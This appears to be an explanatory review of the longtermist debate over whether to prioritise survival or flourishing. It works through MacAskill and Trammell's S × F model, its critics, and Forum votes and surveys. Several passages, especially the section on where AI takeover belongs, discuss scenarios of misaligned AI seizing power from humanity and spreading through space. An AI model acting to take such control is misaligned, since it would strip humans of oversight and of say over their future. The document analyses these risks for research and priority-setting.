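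The last defence does not need any upper limit. The best use of matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call what this use produces "valorium". If so, a future full of valorium would be superb, and every other future would be nearly worthless by comparison. A survey offers a little evidence for this, since over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other side, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and people in straw polls by MacAskill and Assadi were generally unwilling to take a 50 per cent risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best use is so much better.

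Even if the claim is true, different groups may divide up space. If groups that want valorium get 30 per cent of the galaxies, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the best one, and a small increase in their share makes it slightly better. This is the most convincing argument against Dichotomy because it only requires several groups with different values to get a share. It is less convincing as an argument that anyone can improve the outcome, because with thousands of independent groups, the total value would probably end up near the average and might be very hard to shift.

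MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who is half convinced of Dichotomy and half convinced that futures vary smoothly should expect a mixture of the two, which is not all or nothing. This argument fails if the best futures are enormously better under Dichotomy than under the smooth view, because Dichotomy then dominates the average. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to views on which the best futures are better still, without end.

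Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that the argument against Maxipok targets too strong a claim. He treats Maxipok as a rule of thumb, to be judged by how often it gives good advice. Before giving it up, he would want practical guidance on finding better options as well as proof that some exist. He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most things that people could lock in, and that would predictably move the future away from the best outcomes, would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been without the lock-in. Each of these would then be an existential catastrophe in its own right. He allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

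This defends Maxipok better than it defends putting survival first in MacAskill and Trammell's sense, because they set the cut-off for failing to survive much closer to zero. Both sides would want to prevent a permanent dictatorship worth 5 per cent of a best feasible future, but Cotton-Barratt could class it as an existential catastrophe, while MacAskill and Trammell would class it as survival with low F.

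The strong form of Dichotomy can change the paper's values for S and F without any change in what people expect to happen. Suppose S is 0.8, and F is 0.1 because a tenth of surviving futures are nearly perfect and the rest are worth almost exactly nothing. If events before 2100 lock in which kind of future humanity gets, the worthless futures count as failures to survive. S is then 0.08 and F is close to 1, so nearly all the room for improvement is in S.

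### Neglect and robustness

MacAskill expects survival to attract more resources because people badly want to live. He wrote in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that existential risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that such failures are normal for anything that takes a little foresight. People spend more time and money on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who does not die of something else.

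MacAskill replied that people care much more about not dying in the next ten years. They will pay huge sums to avoid dying, and they almost never do anything they know has a 5 per cent chance of killing them. He argued that for existential risk to be high, many lab employees, politicians and advisers would have to fail catastrophically at looking after themselves. Shah mostly agreed, but said that people often fail in this way when looking after themselves requires foresight, and that a group can act irrationally even if most of its members do not.

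Mathers argued that refusing to build something dangerous does little to protect a lab if another lab builds it anyway, and that one leading lab with too much confidence in its own safety work may be enough to cause a disaster. Mathers also suggested that some leaders might knowingly take the risk, since someone who cares enormously about being the first to have a superintelligence that obeys them could accept a large chance of death.

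Shah and Mathers give good reasons to doubt that the wish to survive will lead people to protect themselves enough. Altruists should therefore hesitate to leave survival to everyone else. But these arguments don't affect MacAskill and Trammell's estimate of neglectedness, which measures how much people spend on each problem today. JackM, another commenter, agreed with Shah that the risk could be high and with MacAskill that flourishing is more neglected.

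West also questioned whether work on flourishing is robust. JackM had called flourishing the more robust goal, since survival is good only if the future is good. West replied that robustness is much harder to achieve in practice, and that preventing extinction often seems to be among the most robust things anyone can do. He gave the example of legal rights for digital beings. Rights might protect these beings from harm, but the beings could soon outnumber humans so heavily that humans lost control. JackM thought a world full of happy digital beings would be a flourishing one, whoever was in charge. Their disagreement gives West some support, because it shows that people who want a better future may disagree about which policies would bring it about. MacAskill accepted that particular projects to promote flourishing might not be robust.

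Tremlett gave a similar reason for his vote in the 2025 debate. Visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, so he was uncomfortable with doing much more than making sure there is a future. He said that most moral views recommend preventing extinction, and he knew of no other way to shape the future with such wide support. OscarD, another voter, added that preventing extinction has a far broader coalition behind it than making the future large and amazing.

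MacAskill shares the worry about utopias. He proposes that people aim for what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for one particular ideal. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be open and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. This proposal answers Tremlett well, because it doesn't require anyone to know now what the best future looks like. It answers West less well, since West can still ask which projects would reliably get society there. One such project is lowering existential risk, which is work on survival.

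### What longtermists think

The Forum's debate week in March 2025 asked users to place themselves on a scale between the two kinds of work. The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image, without figures. Many of the voters who explained in Tremlett's thread why they favoured preventing extinction mentioned tractability. Bella voted that way mostly because she was pessimistic about how much anyone can do to improve futures in which humanity survives. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Derek Shiller argued the opposite, saying that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future and that there are many points at which thoughtful people might influence decisions that set its course.

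Voters interpreted the debate statement differently. It counted any intelligent life from Earth as "us", so an AI that killed everyone and took over would not necessarily have caused an extinction. William Kiely thought this definition completely changed the statement's meaning, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Cotton-Barratt voted the other way. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but that nearly all of it concerned the value of futures in which "we" survive. Two people who wanted more work on AI takeover could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

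By May 2026, Hutchinson had noticed that longtermists were paying less attention to extinction than they had a decade earlier, and more to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She suggests three changes in the world that might justify this. Alignment looks more promising than some people expected. AI is improving fast enough to outpace governments, but gradually enough for a few people to see what is coming and plan to take control of it. And the US federal government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

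She is not sure that these are the real reasons. Far more people find a power grab plausible than extinction, so campaigners may have started to emphasise that risk, perhaps without noticing, to keep a broad coalition together. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks that would not kill everyone, and worries that she is partly just following the people around her. Tobias Häberli agreed in a reply that priorities had shifted over the previous two years, but remembered more discussion of positive visions for the future a decade ago. He thought the strong focus on extinction just before the shift was unusual.

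MacAskill responded with a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. He combined the rankings using Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
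| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3= | AI's effects on what people believe and how they coordinate and make decisions |
| 3= | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that the respondents were probably not typical. A single survey also cannot show that anyone's priorities have changed. The ranking fits Hutchinson's impression in one respect, since biological risks, the area where the danger is most clearly extinction, came fifth. But misaligned AI came second, and of two of the clearest examples of work on flourishing, AI rights came seventh and space governance came last.

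## Disputes over what the model counts and leaves out

### Worlds that need saving

Work on survival makes a difference only when it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell argue that a world so close to catastrophe is probably doing badly in general and is unlikely to have a very good future. If so, the futures this work saves are worth less than the average future, and multiplying a gain in S by F overstates the benefit.

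Their example has two equally likely states of the world:

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

The average risk is 20 per cent and the average F is 10 per cent. Now suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is

(0.38 × 0.5) / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.95

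The expected value of the saved future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed.

The original calculation starts from an F of 10 per cent, but the model defines F as the value of the future given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often. About 61 per cent of surviving worlds are well run (0.49 out of 0.80), which makes the starting F about 12 per cent. The fall to 1.9 per cent is therefore slightly steeper than in the original calculation.

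The other check matters more. The 95 per cent figure assumes that an intervention prevents the same share of the risk in both worlds. Preventing a tenth of it means 0.2 points in the well-run world and 3.8 points in the badly run one, so nearly all the rescues happen in the bad world. An intervention that cut the risk by one point in each world would rescue both equally often. The average future it saved would be worth 10 per cent, and the penalty that MacAskill and Trammell calculate would disappear. (Ten per cent is still a little below the 12 per cent for surviving worlds in general.)

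Ben West doubted that the risk depends much on how well run the world is. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he wrote that his estimate of the risk depends largely on how hard it is to align AI and how likely AI is to improve its own software explosively, and that neither seemed to have much bearing on how good a surviving future would be. MacAskill replied that if alignment were impossibly hard, nobody's work would prevent the catastrophe, and that in a well-run world other people would have prevented it anyway. One person's work makes the difference in worlds where success was possible but nobody else had managed it, which MacAskill expects to be "pretty messed up". This is a good reason to think that most rescues happen in badly run worlds, but a weaker reason to think that such worlds have poor futures billions of years later.

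The effect could go the other way. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much an AI can do with a given amount of computation. Nobody knows the upper limit. If it is very high, AI may become dangerous faster, which makes a takeover more likely, but a good civilisation could also produce more value with the same computers. Someone who prevented a takeover would then have evidence that their world's future is unusually valuable. Swapping the two risks in the table raises the average value of a saved future from 1.9 per cent to 18.1 per cent. MacAskill and Trammell still think that saved worlds are probably worse, because they are unsure how strongly efficiency is linked to either risk or value, but they call the matter debatable.

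Larks, another commenter, thought competition was a much bigger counterexample. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has done a lot of good, but it also drives the risk from AI. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish.

MacAskill accepted most of the history but doubted that it applies much to a world with AGI. Liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at scientific and economic growth, and he does not expect that to set societies apart in future. He also pointed out that if the value of the future is a product of many factors, the average outcome is better when they succeed or fail together, as they might under one decision-maker. For example, if two factors each have an even chance of being 1 or 0.1, their product averages 0.30 if they are independent and 0.505 if they always match.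 MacAskill said he was torn about centralisation and shared the presumption against it. The fivefold discount is only an illustration, because the direction of the effect is disputed.

### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. Pessimism about the future weakens the case for work on survival but not the case for work on flourishing. If S is 0.8 and F is −0.1, then S × F is −0.08. Raising S to 0.9 lowers the product to −0.09, which means that preventing catastrophes does harm. If F is zero, work on survival achieves nothing. In both cases, raising F by a given amount does as much good as it would if F were positive.

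F can also be positive when some surviving futures contain astronomical suffering, which the model counts under F. Suppose that 15 per cent of surviving futures are worth 1, 5 per cent are worth −1 and the rest are worth almost nothing. F is then 0.1. If S is 0.8, raising the terrible futures from −1 to 0 would gain 0.04, twice as much as removing every risk to survival.

In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, JackM described two ways survival could turn out badly. Most wild animals may have bad lives, and people may never find a way to help them. People may also create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer, perhaps to use them for something. MacAskill agreed that survival could be bad, and said this was part of why he works on flourishing. But he expected wild animals to be a vanishingly small part of the future population. The sun produces about 2 billion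 times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so digital minds could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in this solar system alone. If he is right, how people treat digital minds matters far more than whether they help wild animals.

JackM also noted that a disaster might kill every human and leave wild animals alive. Commenting on Hutchinson's post, Matthew Rendall suggested that if wild animals' lives are bad on balance, the worst outcome might be for humans alone to die out, because people may be the animals' best chance of help. That would be a reason to prioritize preventing pandemics over preventing AI takeover, which could wipe out all sentient life. Rendall was far from confident that wild animals' lives are bad.

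If some futures are bad, the argument about saved worlds implies that preventing catastrophes can do harm even when F is well above zero, as MacAskill and Trammell mention in a footnote. If F in the badly run world of their example is changed from 1 per cent to −2 per cent, surviving futures are still worth about 11 per cent on average, but the futures that somebody has to save are worth about −1 per cent.

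One critic of the *Better Futures* essays objects to the model in "No Easy Eutopia", which treats the value of a future as a product of factors between zero and one. Such a product can never be negative, but a civilisation that filled space with suffering wildlife, or gave digital minds no moral consideration, could be worse than no civilisation, and giving it more power would make things worse. Allowing negative factors would not solve the problem, because two terrible mistakes would multiply to a positive value. The objection is correct about the essay's model, but it does not apply to S × F, where F can be negative. Including the bad futures would lower F further and make flourishing look even more important.

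Moorhouse answered a similar objection in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. The questioner expected future people to change themselves and their descendants so much that the future would be neutral on average. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. He described several coherent grounds for optimism. For example, someone might trust future people to work out what is valuable, or might want little for themselves and expect trade to keep the rest of the universe free of anything repugnant. He added that the essays give reasons to doubt these views.

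Leaving out bad futures is reasonable in an essay about making good futures better, but it is harder to defend in a comparison with survival, because the value of survival depends on whether F is positive. The essays' case for a low F rests on doubts about whether people will find the right values and act on them, and those doubts also remove some of the reasons for thinking F is above zero.

### Where AI takeover belongs

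The model classifies takeovers by the value of the future that follows, so some AI takeovers lower S and others lower F. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this definition splits human coups in the same way. They kept it partly because it counts the classic AI takeover, which destroys essentially all value, as a failure to survive.

Commenting on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, MacAskill wrote that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is a long-term future. He thinks that an AI that took power from humanity would almost certainly still spread to the stars. He puts the chance that the human species would survive this century after such a takeover at over 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. Supporting all of today's civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so humanity could survive even if only a few AIs cared slightly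 about keeping people around.

These views explain why he put the chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1 per cent. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50 per cent. The second figure falls if the event's effects must also be predictable, but he didn't think it falls enough to change the comparison.

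Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of failing to survive*. The 1 per cent leaves out the classic case of such a failure, an AI that fills the galaxies with worthless structures, because that AI would have spread to the stars. The 50 per cent includes changes for the better.

Other estimates differ even more widely, partly because people disagree about whether AI successors count as survivors. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Forum, Moorhouse put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out this century at much less than 1 per cent. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that the AI itself did not survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally, and put the chance of extinction without a global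 moratorium at about 90 per cent.

MacAskill suggested asking instead about a point of no return, in which a disaster this century kills humans and most other mammals, no other species ever develops technology, and life on Earth eventually dies out. He put the chance of this at 1 to 5 per cent. A year later, he gave a somewhat lower figure for a very similar event. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen found it plausible that a technological culture like ours would be very unlikely to evolve again, which would perhaps make an engineered pandemic the main danger. If so, MacAskill and Trammell are wrong to expect a successor species, and preventing pandemics is worth considerably more than they suggest.

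Under the 0.1 per cent threshold, a pleasant future can also count as a failure to survive*. MacAskill's common-sense utopia is an example if its people never leave the solar system, as in the version he gave in the symposium. About 10^22 stars are within reach. If value rises in proportion to resources, and a best feasible future uses even a millionth of those stars, this utopia is worth far less than 0.1 per cent of that future. Any law that permanently kept people in the solar system would then count as an existential catastrophe.

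The threshold matters most when many futures lie close to it. For example, someone might expect a 20 per cent chance of a worthless future, an 8 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 72 per cent chance of an ordinary future that becomes permanent by 2100.

| Value of an ordinary future | S | F | S × F | Scale of flourishing relative to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of the best | 0.80 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 35 |
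| 0.05% of the best | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 | 0 |

Moving ordinary futures from just above the threshold to just below it hardly changes the expected value, but it cuts the scale of flourishing from 35 times that of survival to zero. A project to replace ordinary futures with better ones does about the same amount of good in both cases. Comparing projects by their effect on S × F is therefore safer than arguing about which factor is the bigger problem.

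Estimates of neglectedness face the same difficulty. MacAskill and Trammell count AI safety as survival work when they estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. If many AI takeovers would lead to futures worth more than 0.1 per cent of the best, much of the money spent on AI safety already goes to flourishing. Comparing particular kinds of work avoids this problem. For example, MacAskill estimated in May 2026 that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power through AI.

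### Risk after this century

The model divides out the risk after this century, on the assumption that nobody can now change it. JackM's objection, that longtermists should want lasting security from existential risk, matters if people can. The model then needs a third factor, L, for the chance of surviving later centuries:

EV ≈ S × L × F

With S = 0.8, L = 0.5 and F = 0.1, the expected value is 0.04. Removing all risk this century would add 0.01, removing all later risk would add 0.04, and making every surviving future a best feasible one would add 0.36. On these numbers, later risk is four times as large a problem as risk this century, but only a ninth as large as the lack of flourishing.

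MacAskill expects work on later risk to look more like work on flourishing, for example by making human decisions wiser. Arepo disagreed and gave the example of space settlement. At a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 100,000 years. An even chance would require cutting the yearly risk about 300-fold. Arepo could not see how wisdom would do that without extreme authoritarian control, but thought independent settlements could.

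Arepo's rough model gives a better than even chance of lasting 100,000 years with four settlements and a 91 per cent chance with five. Arepo describes it as dividing the yearly risk by the square root of the number of settlements, but that would leave practically no chance of lasting that long. The percentages only make sense if the risk is raised to the power of that square root. So the numbers are weak evidence, though the example shows that people might lower later risk without becoming wiser. Settling space could still have a large effect on F. OscarD, commenting on Hutchinson's post, worried that if the first missions to other galaxies carry bad values, the future will probably be bad too.

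Later risk matters less if it will fall anyway. MacAskill quoted Carl Shulman, who thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that civilisation will reach a robust state if it survives the next few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pandemics, settlements in space could survive local disasters, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. However, MacAskill and Trammell warn that worlds where people prevent a catastrophe may be less likely than others to reach safety, because most preventable catastrophes happen in worlds where the yearly risk is high and another may soon follow.

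The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument in *High risk, low reward*. He shows that if every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth only f × v, however high the risk is. People who think the risk is high can best defend the astronomical value of reducing it by assuming that it will soon fall to a very low level, but Thorstad thinks the evidence that it will is weak.

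### Telling the two kinds of work apart

jackva, a Forum user who has advised wealthy donors outside effective altruism, doubted that the comparison is much use in practice, because few interventions differ predictably in whether they help survival or flourishing. If every project that added a point to S also added a tenth of a point to F, people would choose the same projects whichever they cared about. The organiser of the Forum's debate was unsure whether jackva was right. AI safety is a large field, the organiser replied, and the distinction might help people decide which part of it to work in or fund.

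Several examples support jackva. Hutchinson notes that pausing AI development would give the world more time to prepare for all sorts of risks, and that protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would help reveal many of the largest ones. Bella suggests in reply that a totalitarian ruler might hand more control to AI to stay in power, which would make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. In that case, preventing dictatorship would also help humanity survive.

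Preventing disasters that fall short of extinction can also improve F. Denkenberger argued under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the main long-term benefit of preparing for global catastrophes is a better future rather than a lower risk of extinction. After a nuclear war, countries that knew how to feed everyone would have less reason to fight over food, and might keep better values. MacAskill agreed that a nuclear war could do great long-term harm without killing everyone, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies, but he wanted to hear more about why preparing for such a war would improve the long-term future.

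Hutchinson still sees real choices. People can work directly on risks that could kill everyone, such as pandemics created with AI's help. They can also choose whether to focus on preventing AI from seizing power or on preventing humans from using AI to seize it. These dangers differ because human rulers usually have a use for other humans, while a misaligned AI may not. jackva's doubt is most convincing for broad measures such as a pause, and much less so for the governance of distant galaxies, which could greatly change F while barely affecting S this century.
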